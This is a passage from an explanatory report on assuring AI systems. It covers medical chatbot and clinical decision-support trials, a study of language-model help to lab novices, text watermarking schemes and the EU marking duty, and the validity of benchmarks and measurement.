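|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The chatbot users did no better than the control group on either measure.

The right-hand column matters more for safety than the fall from 95% to 35%, which got most of the attention. A patient can get to hospital in time without knowing the name of the condition. On their own, the models chose the right action in only 56.3% of cases, so even users who passed on every detail and followed every reply would have done the wrong thing more than four times in ten.

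### Where the information got lost

For a chatbot to help someone identify a condition, the user has to describe the relevant symptoms, the model has to recognise the condition, and the user has to pick it out of the reply. Let a be the share of users who describe enough and b the share who then pick out the right condition. If users never succeed in any other way, the trial's figures give:

0.949 · a · b = 0.345

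The product a·b is then about 0.36, as it would be if users managed each of their two tasks about 60% of the time. This is a simplification, since some people guess correctly without help, but it shows why a more knowledgeable model might change little. If the model's 94.9% rose to 100% while a and b stayed the same, the users' result would rise only from 34.5% to 36.4%. Exam-style tests like those in Bedi and colleagues' review measure only the model's part.

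Bean and colleagues read about 30 of the conversations. About half the time, the mistakes seemed to be the users' own, according to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*. People often gave incomplete or incorrect information. The models also made mistakes and could change their advice after small changes in wording. One participant reported a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and the "worst headache ever", and the chatbot correctly sent them to hospital. Another described the same symptoms but called the headache "terrible", and the chatbot told them to lie down in a dark room. Testers could look for this fault without recruiting anyone by rewording the same complaint many times, much as Resaro did with questions for the Singapore legal tool.

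Testing how people read the replies is harder. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) explains that the replies often mixed good and poor recommendations, so users struggled to tell which to follow. Some misunderstood or ignored the advice.

Developers often test medical chatbots on simulated patients instead of real users, but the simulated patients were a poor guide to the trial's participants, who often left out relevant facts. This is probably because a language model playing a patient has the whole scenario in its prompt and tends to recite it when asked, so *a* is close to 1 before the test begins. A simulator could copy real users' omissions, but someone would first have to record them.

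There are two reasonable objections to the trial. Ethan Goh of Stanford told CNA that people may behave differently when the symptoms are their own. It isn't clear which way this would change the results, because real patients know how much it hurts and have more reason to be careful, but they don't have a tidy written description in front of them. OpenAI replied that it had since retired the model in the trial and that, according to internal data, its newer models make far fewer mistakes. Those data are about the model's replies, so they don't show whether users now make better decisions. A newer model might still help by asking better questions, which would raise a.

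### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

GPT-4o seemed to do more good in Nairobi, where Penda Health runs a network of primary care clinics. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool Penda had built on the model.

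AI Consult reviews the patient's electronic record instead of chatting with the clinician. When the clinician finishes a part of the record and moves on, the software sends the model the record so far and a summary of relevant guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, yellow means advice the clinician can choose to open, and red opens a warning the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

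From the end of January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. To count errors, 108 physicians read the notes of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, from March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The paper estimates that the tool averts one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

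Despite a 57% error rate, only 4.3% of patients treated without the tool and 3.8% of those treated with it said they were not feeling better when Penda telephoned them eight days later. Chance could easily explain the difference between the groups, and only about 39% of patients responded. Perhaps most of them would have recovered whatever the clinician did. Patients' behaviour is also an unreliable guide to the quality of care. They were less likely to seek care elsewhere if the physicians judged their medicine inappropriate (7.9% against 12.3%), presumably because they had received what they wanted.

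The physicians' ratings have problems too. The physicians saw only the notes, and AI Consult led clinicians to write longer ones, so part of the improvement may be in the record-keeping rather than in the care. Physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether it contained an error. Korom and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate the visits. It agreed with the physicians better than they agreed with one another, but its ratings showed a 21.5% fall in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. An LLM judge that agrees well with experts may therefore still favour one of the groups being compared.

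OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis. Seven of the 18 authors work there. Hiding the groups from the physicians gives some protection against bias, but a company's study of its own model needs an independent check.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial one. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, but several Penda staff were again co-authors. The team enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return with unresolved symptoms, a missed diagnosis or a death.

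There were 102 failures among 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 among 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the team estimated 23% lower odds of failure with AI, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reverses the direction, probably because the groups drew patients from the clinics in different proportions. One clinic contributed 585 patients to the control group and only 90 to the AI group. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which a reader could easily take for a fall in the raw rate. The notes improved again, with six Kenyan family physicians more often judging the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult.

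### Do training and workflow explain the difference?

The Oxford and Kenyan studies both included GPT-4o, so a better model can't fully explain the better result at Penda. AI Consult removes much of what the Oxford participants found difficult. It reads the record, so nobody has to decide what to tell the model, and a clinician is better placed than a patient to judge the reply.

However, the studies measured different things. The Kenyan trial found a benefit in physicians' ratings of notes, while the Oxford participants had to make decisions themselves. The Kenyan trial found no significant benefit on treatment failure, which matters more to patients than either of these measures.

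Penda's experience is better evidence that workflow matters. Clinicians had to press a button to consult an earlier version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The newer version ran automatically, but in its first weeks clinicians left a red warning unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as colleagues whose warnings the software recorded but did not display. Penda then sped up the software, coached the clinicians and showed them how they compared with their peers. The rate fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at about 40% without it. The reduction in treatment errors was 13% in this later period and 4% in the first month, when it was not statistically significant. Because Penda improved the software and the coaching at around the same time, we can't tell how much each contributed.

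An infant's death in the first month shows why the rest of the application matters. The child had vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and AI Consult generated several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. A test of the model's output would have counted this as a success, but red alerts weren't reliably visible on clinicians' screens at that time, and Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw them.

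Training is not enough either. In the 2026 trial, in which Penda added no incentives to use the tool, clinicians also failed to act fully on much useful advice. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought their decision to follow or disregard it was clinically justified in only 28.4% of cases.

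Better design may also help people without training. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), researchers invited 5,960 American adults to prepare for a medical appointment with a chatbot. Some used a chatbot with minimal instructions, and others used one of two versions that worked through set steps. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient's health, and participants who had them more often felt prepared. But participants answered a survey right after the chat, so the study can't show whether their appointments went better.

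There are signs that access to a chatbot might not help patients. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a field experiment that gave randomly chosen patients access to one. These patients were less satisfied, found communication with their physicians less smooth, and expressed less intention to follow medical advice. This is worrying if the physicians' advice was good. But the paper also suggests that informed patients may lead physicians to prescribe less, and patients may be right to question an unnecessary prescription.

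### Novices in a laboratory

In biosecurity, governments and AI companies worry that language models, which do well on biology benchmarks, could teach novices to make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether the benchmark results carry over to a physical laboratory.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks, in order, were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes. Half the participants could use the internet, with language models blocked. The other half could also use any model from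 Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models.

Only 4 of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They estimate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

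In the Oxford trial, failing to find a benefit counted against the chatbots. Here it sounds reassuring, but an assurer has to be more careful, because a claim that a model gives novices no dangerous help needs a low upper limit on the effect. An analysis that pooled all the tasks put the improvement on a typical task at 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, and 2.62 isn't low. The team chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Other results also point towards some help. People with language models succeeded at growing cells more often (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance), and their completion rate was higher on 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked.

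Both the models and the users contributed to the weak result. In the DNA task, participants requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often gave incorrect sequences and reagents. Four in ten participants never uploaded an image to a model. Heavier use of the models did not predict success at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Handling cells may be easier to learn by watching.

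### What trials cost and how soon they date

Participants in the laboratory trial attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of more than 22,000 paid hours. At the Massachusetts minimum wage of $15 an hour, their pay would be about $340,000, not including the laboratory, materials and staff.

In Kenya the model cost about four US cents per patient. The expensive part is finding enough patients to measure a rare outcome. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is roughly:

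n = 16 · p(1 − p)/d²

Here p is the average of the two groups' rates. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. The simple formula gives about 47,000 patients per group for detecting a fall from 2% to 1.75%. The team had multiplied the formula's result by 1.5 because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, and doing the same here gives a total of about 141,000. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The team decided not to extend the trial.

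By the time such work appears, the model has usually changed. GPT-5 came out about two weeks before the laboratory trial ended, and Hong and colleagues published six months after the last session. Agweyu and colleagues published eleven months after enrolling their last patient, and describe their result as a benchmark for one moment rather than a lasting estimate. The success rates therefore don't apply to newer products, but the ways people failed will probably last longer, since users don't learn which symptoms to mention when a model is replaced.

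A deployer can look for a gap as large as Oxford's with a much smaller test. Suppose a clinic asks 30 patients to try its chatbot on written scenarios and 10 identify the right condition. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 19% to 51%, which is enough to show that a 95% score for the model alone doesn't carry over to these users. The clinic could repeat a test this small after each major update. But it would need nearly 400 people in each group to show that the chatbot improves on a web search by ten percentage points, say from 35% to 45%.

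## Text watermarking: theory that reached products and law

Research on watermarking text has been more useful to deployers than research on likelihood, hallucination and medical knowledge, which has given them few numbers they can use directly. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's choice of words, which readers don't notice but a program with the right secret key can detect. Google has marked text from its Gemini chatbots since 2024, Anthropic began marking Claude's text in August 2026, and EU law now requires providers to make generated text detectable.

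Text watermarking is meant to show that a text came from a given model, with a known rate of false alarms. A university investigating an essay can't inspect the logs of the company whose model may have written it. Detectors that judge by style need no help from that company, but their accuracy depends on how much machine writing differs from human writing. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023 because of low accuracy (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026, *Watermarks Without Verification*). Such detectors also flag the work of non-native English writers as machine-written more often, because a limited vocabulary looks predictable.

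### The green list

The method of Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, relies on the fact that a model often has several good candidates for the next token. At each step:

1. A program combines the preceding token with a secret key to get a number that looks random but is always the same for the same token and key.
2. That number determines a split of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
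3. The program adds a constant, δ, to the model's raw score for every green token, and then samples as usual.

Adding δ multiplies the odds of a green token by e^δ. If the green tokens had a total probability p before the nudge, they now have:

p·e^δ / (p·e^δ + 1 − p)

Suppose δ is 2 and the hospital's summariser has written "the lungs look". If "clear" and "normal" each had a probability of 50% and only "clear" is green, its probability rises to 88%. But if the model gave a red word a probability of 99.9%, that word still has a probability of 99.3% after the nudge. *Optimizing watermarks for large language models* (2023) explains that this is the logic of the method, with the nudge favouring green tokens substantially only where this doesn't hurt the text.

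To test a text, somebody with the key works out the lists again and counts the green tokens, without needing the model or the user's question. If G of the T tokens are green and g is the green share of the vocabulary, the score is:

z = (G − gT) / √(T·g·(1 − g))

A writer without the key picks green tokens only by chance, so G should be close to gT. The denominator is the standard deviation of G in that case. If half the vocabulary is green and 130 of 200 tokens are green, z is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. About one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

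This is unusually helpful to an assurer. The randomness comes from the key, not the writer, so the tester can calculate the false-alarm rate instead of estimating it from a sample. By the 3/n rule, showing the same rate by testing alone would take about 270,000 human texts without a false alarm. The calculation assumes that the colours of different tokens are independent. A contract that repeats a clause twenty times also repeats its colours, so a well-designed detector counts each repeated sequence only once.

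The test fails on short texts because z grows with the square root of length. If 65% of the tokens are green, 200 tokens give a z of 4.2, but 20 tokens give only 1.3, which unmarked text exceeds about 9% of the time. The watermark is also hard to detect in predictable text. If the model has a real choice, like the one between "clear" and "normal", at only one token in ten, the nudge raises the overall green share from 50% to just under 54%. At that share, 200 tokens give a z of about 1.1, and reaching 4 would take about 2,800.

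### Marking text without changing its distribution

The green list changes the probabilities from which the model samples, which slightly but measurably reduces quality. Another family of schemes changes only the source of randomness. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) traces this approach to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Ordinary sampling already uses a random number to choose between two equally likely words, such as "clear" and "normal". If the key and the preceding words supply that number, each word still appears half the time over many contexts, but a person with the key can check whether the choices match it.

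The detector must work from the text alone, without the model's probabilities. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, which chooses each token by a tournament. In the simplest version, the key and the last few tokens determine a value of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The program draws two candidates from the model's distribution and picks the one with the higher value, breaking ties at random.

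Suppose "clear" has value 1 and "normal" has value 0. The program draws "clear" twice a quarter of the time, "normal" twice a quarter of the time, and one of each half the time. "Clear" therefore wins 75% of the time. In another context "normal" is equally likely to have the advantage, so neither word gains on average. The chosen words still tend to have higher values than chance would give them. If pᵢ is the probability of word i, their average value is:

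½ + ¼·(1 − Σpᵢ²)

The sum is the chance that both draws give the same word. For two equally likely words, the average is 0.625, compared with 0.5 in unmarked text. For words with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, it is only 0.505, so this test also fails on predictable text. The full scheme starts with more candidates and runs several rounds, each with its own key, so that each token provides more evidence.

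The same few words always produce the same values, so the watermark would keep favouring the same next word whenever a phrase recurred within a response. SynthID-Text therefore does not apply the watermark when a context recurs. Nemecek and colleagues point out that repeated responses to the same prompt still become more alike unless the provider takes steps to vary them.

According to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), Google tested the scheme on live traffic by comparing users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across about 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not. It found no statistically significant difference. Nemecek and colleagues note that Google used the version designed to leave individual responses unchanged, and published only aggregate results. The trial therefore mainly checks that the engineers implemented the scheme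 correctly. The ratings also don't measure how well the detector works.

### Detection on open models

Nemecek and colleagues measured detection with the public version of SynthID-Text on two models that anyone can download. They set the threshold to falsely flag 1% of unwatermarked outputs. The last two rows give the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
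| Marked prose detected, 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose detected, 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| AUROC, prose | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| AUROC, code | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Detection on code was close to chance. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. The watermark had little effect on quality. It changed the measured output on prose no more than a new random seed did. The share of programs that passed their tests fell by about three percentage points on Llama and didn't fall on Gemma.

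The detector in this experiment averaged the values. Google also distributes a trained detector, which may do better. The prompts were all in English. The results don't show how Gemini or Claude performs, because neither Google nor Anthropic has disclosed its settings.

Better engineering can't remove every weakness. A scheme that preserves a model's output can't leave a mark where the model has no choice of words. Nemecek and colleagues also summarise a result showing that, under certain assumptions about an adversary's abilities, no watermark that preserves quality can withstand every attempt to remove it. Removal still isn't always easy, and marks often survive light editing. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, accept that a detector can't be robust to everything and propose that providers certify it before release, issue signed reports of its findings and recalibrate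 it afterwards.

### The EU marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that machines can detect it as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible, allowing for cost and the state of the art. In *Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges lists an exception for systems that assist with editing or don't substantially alter the user's input. Deployers must separately disclose deepfakes, as well as generated text on matters of public interest unless the text has had human review and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it.

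The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market from that date. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, gave older systems until 2 December 2026, rather than 2 February 2027 as first proposed (Loyens & Loeff, *AI Act Transparency Obligations*, 2026). Both old and new systems now have to comply.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts, sets out the details. Images, audio and video normally need both signed metadata and a watermark. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, which the Code requires for text longer than 200 tokens. Providers must offer a detector, usually free of charge. Because text detection is less reliable, they may restrict it to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers.

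Signing the Code is voluntary, and about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission. The Commission has accepted the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. Non-signatories must show that their own measures are adequate. Signatories must make their systems interoperable by 2 February 2027, according to National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union*.

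The threshold of 200 tokens is roughly 150 words, so the hospital's eighty-word summaries would fall below it. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said the drafters had discussed the threshold with major providers and that marking harms quality only in very short texts. At 200 tokens, the simple detector on the open models missed 61% of marked texts, so a provider could follow the Code's marking rule and still leave many short texts undetected.

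### What an assurer can test

An assurer with access to a detector can measure false alarms by running it on texts that people wrote before the model existed. These should come from the languages and kinds of writing that people will use the detector on. A provider can also score each text against thousands of keys it has never used, to check the calculated false-alarm rate without needing more texts. But this gives an average over keys, and the key in use might favour some common phrases, so the provider still needs to test that key on human writing.

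Even if a detector's false-alarm rate is accurately stated as 1%, many of its accusations can be false. Suppose a university checks 10,000 answers of 200 tokens, of which the model wrote 500. Based on the open-model results, the detector would catch 195 of these and miss 305, and it would wrongly flag 95 of the other 9,500. About a third of its accusations would be false. Using several detectors raises the false-alarm rate, and IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, points out that a checker currently has to try each provider's system in turn. If twenty detectors each have a 1% false-alarm rate and use unrelated keys, an unmarked text has an 18% chance of being flagged by at least one.

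To check detection, the assurer needs marked texts of known length in every language the claim covers. Nemecek and colleagues cite evaluations in 11 languages that found uneven detectability. They know of no company that has published its detector's calibration or its results by language. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes its detector as a private preview for eligible organisations, including regulators and independent researchers.

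Outsiders without a detector can learn much less, as Desyatirikov (2026) found in *Watermark Claims Under Test*. Desyatirikov asked Claude to complete sentences with a random word from a list of four. A watermark's keyed values depend on the preceding tokens, so it should favour different words after different numbers. Ten versions of the test found no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic lists as marked. Experiments on an open model showed one way this could happen: if the watermarking program treats the user's prompt as text that has already occurred, it leaves out the mark where the test looks for it.

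A redesigned test did find an effect. The average share of answers naming the model's favourite fruit varied by 57 percentage points for Fable, depending on the last digit of a long number, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that Anthropic then listed as unmarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than for others, which violated the plan Desyatirikov had set in advance. An open model with no watermark also varied by 59 points. By November, Anthropic listed both comparison models as marked, and the range for one had risen from 12 to 47 points while the other's had hardly changed. Desyatirikov thinks a watermark is now the most likely explanation, but still reports the result for Fable as inconclusive under the original plan.

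A detector's failure to find a watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text. The text may be too short or too predictable, or somebody may have edited it heavily. It may also come from an older model or from another company's model, whose watermark needs a different key. A watermark doesn't prove that Claude is the author either, because Claude also marks its translations of what people have written. According to Anthropic, the watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited.

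### Why companies adopted it

The theory may have reached products and law partly because it provides a false-alarm rate, which universities want to know, and the assumption behind that rate is largely under the designer's control. This wasn't enough to persuade OpenAI, which had built a text watermark and explained in 2024 why it had not released it. According to Nemecek and colleagues, one of OpenAI's concerns was that even a low false-alarm rate would produce many wrongly flagged texts at scale. The companies that did adopt watermarks haven't published their detectors' error rates, so precise rates were probably not their main reason for adopting them.

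Watermarking also fits into the sampling step, so developers don't have to retrain the model or generate extra tokens. Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the SynthID-Text paper, told Axios that a sophisticated method is no use if companies can't run it at scale. But the green list is just as easy to insert, and SynthID-Text is the only scheme that Nemecek and colleagues know to be in consumer products on a large scale. Preserving the model's distribution probably mattered too, because it avoids complaints about quality.

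Google's watermarking researchers worked for the company that made the product, so its use of their method is easy to explain. Anthropic is a better test of whether published research reaches products, because it adopted a competitor's method. Google released the code in October 2024, but Anthropic didn't start marking text until August 2026, so the availability of working code can't explain the timing.

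Anthropic states that it introduced its text watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act, and that it marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit marking by region. It also extended marking to older models within the transition period. The law is a weaker explanation for Google, which announced its text watermark in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* in May 2024, more than two years before the Act's marking duty applied. Google may have been preparing for the Act, which EU lawmakers had agreed on in December 2023.

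Three companies are a small sample, but their histories suggest that a usable method was enough for one to adopt watermarking early, and that legal pressure led another to adopt it. Gemini's watermark came only about two years after Aaronson's proposal, so the case gives little support to the argument that theory takes a long time to become useful. Research also influenced the law. Article 50 ties the duty to technical feasibility and the state of the art, and regulators could have demanded much less without a working method for text.

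## Methods: what the cases share, and proposals for better measurement

Likelihood, hallucination theory, medical benchmarks and watermarking each provide a quantity, but an assurer can use that quantity only if a sound assumption connects it to a claim about the application.

| Line of research | What the assurer needs to know | What the research supplies | Assumption linking the two | Does it hold in use? |
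|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Whether an input is outside the tested range | The probability or density that a model gives the input | Unfamiliar inputs get low values | Not reliably |
| Hallucination theory | How often a product misleads its users | A minimum error rate for a calibrated model | The product is calibrated, and its errors are about rare facts | Mostly not |
| Medical benchmarks | Whether people decide better with the tool | The share of questions the model answers correctly | Users describe the problem fully and follow good advice | Not in the Oxford trial |
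| Watermarking | How often a detector flags human writing | A false-alarm rate calculated from a random key | Human writers' word choices are unrelated to the key | Largely, if the detector handles repeated text |

Watermarking does best because its designers choose the key that the assumption depends on. The other cases depend on assumptions about things no researcher controls, such as what the next strange input will look like or which symptoms a patient will mention.

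### Four faults of method

Much of this research is about models rather than the applications built on them. Medical benchmarks are the clearest example, because they leave out the patient who has to describe the symptoms and act on the reply. The bounds on hallucination likewise describe a model without the further training and retrieval that go into a legal research product.

Another fault is using a proxy without showing its construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. Bishop proposed low likelihood as a sign that an input is unfamiliar in 1994, but no test showed how badly this could fail until 2018. Medical exam scores have similarly been used as a proxy for usefulness to patients.

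Averages are a poor guide where rare failures matter. Suppose 50 of a hospital's 1,000 radiology reports contain a critical finding, and the summariser fails on 20% of those but on only 0.1% of the rest. Its average failure rate of 1.1% may sound tolerable, even though it fails for one in five of the patients who most need a good summary.

Researchers also tend to test once, on fixed data. Corrections to likelihood that worked on one pair of image datasets failed on another, and a law library still cites error rates from spring 2024 in the present tense.

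A test can have any one of these faults without the others, so correcting one isn't enough. A hospital could test its whole application but score the summaries by ROUGE. It could have doctors mark every summary but look only at the average score. Or it could do all of this well and then let the supplier replace the model.

### What 445 benchmarks report

Four selected lines of research can't show how common these faults are. *Measuring what Matters* gives a better idea of how common they are in benchmarks. Andrew Bean, who also led the Oxford trial, and his colleagues started with 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences held between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, a language model cut these to 522, and 29 experts chose and reviewed the final 445.

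| What the benchmark's paper does | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gives a definition that is widely agreed | about 41% |
| Offers evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| Compares it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chooses at least some test items at random | 17.1% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

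I calculated the 41% from two published figures. 78.2% of the benchmarks came with a definition, and reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" often are. In one place the paper applies the 47.8% to all the benchmarks, but its results section shows that the figure covers only those with definitions.

The lack of statistics matters even to readers who only want to know which model is better. Suppose one model scores 84% and another 80% on the same 200 questions. If their errors are unrelated, the margin of sampling error on the difference is about 7.5 percentage points either way, so the second model could easily be better.

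Sampling matters just as much. About 39% of the benchmarks took at least some of their items from whatever data were at hand. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle large numbers.

Even a good benchmark can become less reliable over time. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, generally valid for its purpose. But models scored significantly lower on new questions of the same kind, probably because their training data included the original ones.

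The review counts only what papers report, and a benchmark can be valid even if nobody has argued that it is. When two experts reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so small differences between the percentages are meaningless. But the experts would have to have missed statistical tests in about 150 papers for half the benchmarks to have them, which is hard to believe. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

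Only 35.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with others that measure something similar. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes the simplest mathematical model for such comparisons, the latent factor model. In its basic form, a model's score on benchmark j is:

xⱼ = λⱼ · f + eⱼ

Here f is the ability that nobody can observe directly, λⱼ is how strongly benchmark j depends on it, and eⱼ is everything else that affects the score. If all the scores are on a standard scale and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between benchmarks j and k should be λⱼ · λₖ. Two benchmarks with values of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. A correlation of 0.2 would mean that at least one of them mostly measures something else.

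A high correlation between two benchmarks is weak evidence that they measure the same ability, because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. Mathematics and history scores, for example, may rise together for that reason alone. An assurer would learn more from correlating benchmark scores with failures in use.

### Three failures seen in deployment

Mondal and Bhardwaj looked for similar faults in deployed systems. They report 28 cases, although one passage says 25, and name three recurring failures.

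Proxy displacement means treating an easy measure as if it were the thing that matters. In one case, a health programme used the cost of a patient's care to measure need, so it enrolled too few Black patients. In another, coding assistants did well on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes a set of tests, but nearly 40% of their solutions had security weaknesses.

Distributional concealment happens when an average hides differences between groups of people or places. Temporal collapse means mistaking people's performance while using the tool for lasting ability. A hospital could repeat its test of the summariser every month and never learn that its junior doctors had become worse at reading full reports. It would have to test the doctors without the summariser to find out.

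Mondal and Bhardwaj therefore measure utility as a list of changes:

U = C_after − C_before

C is a list of a person's abilities, such as the quality of their decisions with the tool and what they can still do without it. Mondal and Bhardwaj calculate U separately for each group of users. In their invented example, a company is considering a coding assistant for 5,000 engineers, and utility is +0.4 for senior engineers and −0.3 for junior ones. With 3,000 senior and 2,000 junior engineers, the average would be +0.12. A manager who saw only that figure would probably approve the assistant, even though it would make the 2,000 junior engineers worse at their jobs.

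Mondal and Bhardwaj were looking for failures, so their cases show that these failures happen but not how often. Several of the systems are not generative AI. One, a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of patients. The faults are therefore older than generative models, and other fields have had time to work on them.

### Measuring hallucination in discharge summaries

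*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) borrows from political science, where researchers have long had to measure disputed concepts such as democracy. It adapts Robert Adcock and David Collier's four-level framework: the background concept, the systematized concept, the measurement instruments and the measurements. Its main example is text that demeans social groups, but the method also works for a hospital.

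Suppose the hospital wants its application to draft discharge summaries, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened during a stay. Before using it, the hospital needs to know how often the summaries contain hallucinations.

The background concept is the loose collection of meanings people give the word. A doctor may think of an invented diagnosis, while a lawyer may think of any statement the record doesn't support, even a true one. A summary that repeats a wrong dose from the record is false but faithful to its source.

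The systematized concept is an explicit definition. The hospital might define a hallucination as "a statement about diagnoses, medicines, tests or follow-up that the patient's record contradicts or does not support". Under this definition, leaving out an allergy is not a hallucination, so the hospital has to measure omissions separately.

The hospital then chooses indicators, the variables that testers will count. These could be doses that differ from the record, tests that never took place, and possible diagnoses stated as certain. The hospital also has to decide how to combine the counts. Adding them up would score a summary with three slightly wrong dates as worse than one with a tenfold overdose. It would be better to fail any summary with an error that could change the patient's care.

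The measurement instruments put the definition into practice. For example, two doctors could compare each summary with the record, following written guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a third could settle disagreements. The hospital would try the guidelines on a few summaries first, because doctors will disagree about cases that nobody foresaw. An LLM judge with the same guidelines would be another instrument for the same concept.

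The hospital gets measurements by applying the instruments to actual summaries. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) adds a useful template for this step: measure the amount of a concept in instances from a population. Here the amount is the share of summaries that fail, the instances are summaries with their records, and the population might be all adult discharges over the next six months. If the doctors find 6 failures in a random sample of 300, the estimate is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%.

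Chouldechova and colleagues warn that a sample of deliberately difficult cases will greatly overstate how often failures occur in ordinary use. Suppose patients who take ten or more medicines make up half the sample but only a tenth of discharges. If 8% of their summaries fail and 1% of the others do, the sample's failure rate is 4.5%. Weighting each group by its real share of discharges gives 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.7%.

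### Checking the measurement

Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence about whether a measurement is valid:

- Face validity is whether the definition and method look reasonable. A family doctor might notice that the guidelines ignore abbreviations.
- Content validity is whether they cover what matters. A pharmacist might point out that no indicator covers medicines the hospital had stopped.
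- Convergent validity is whether the results agree with other sound measures. The doctors' labels and those of an already validated LLM judge should be similar.
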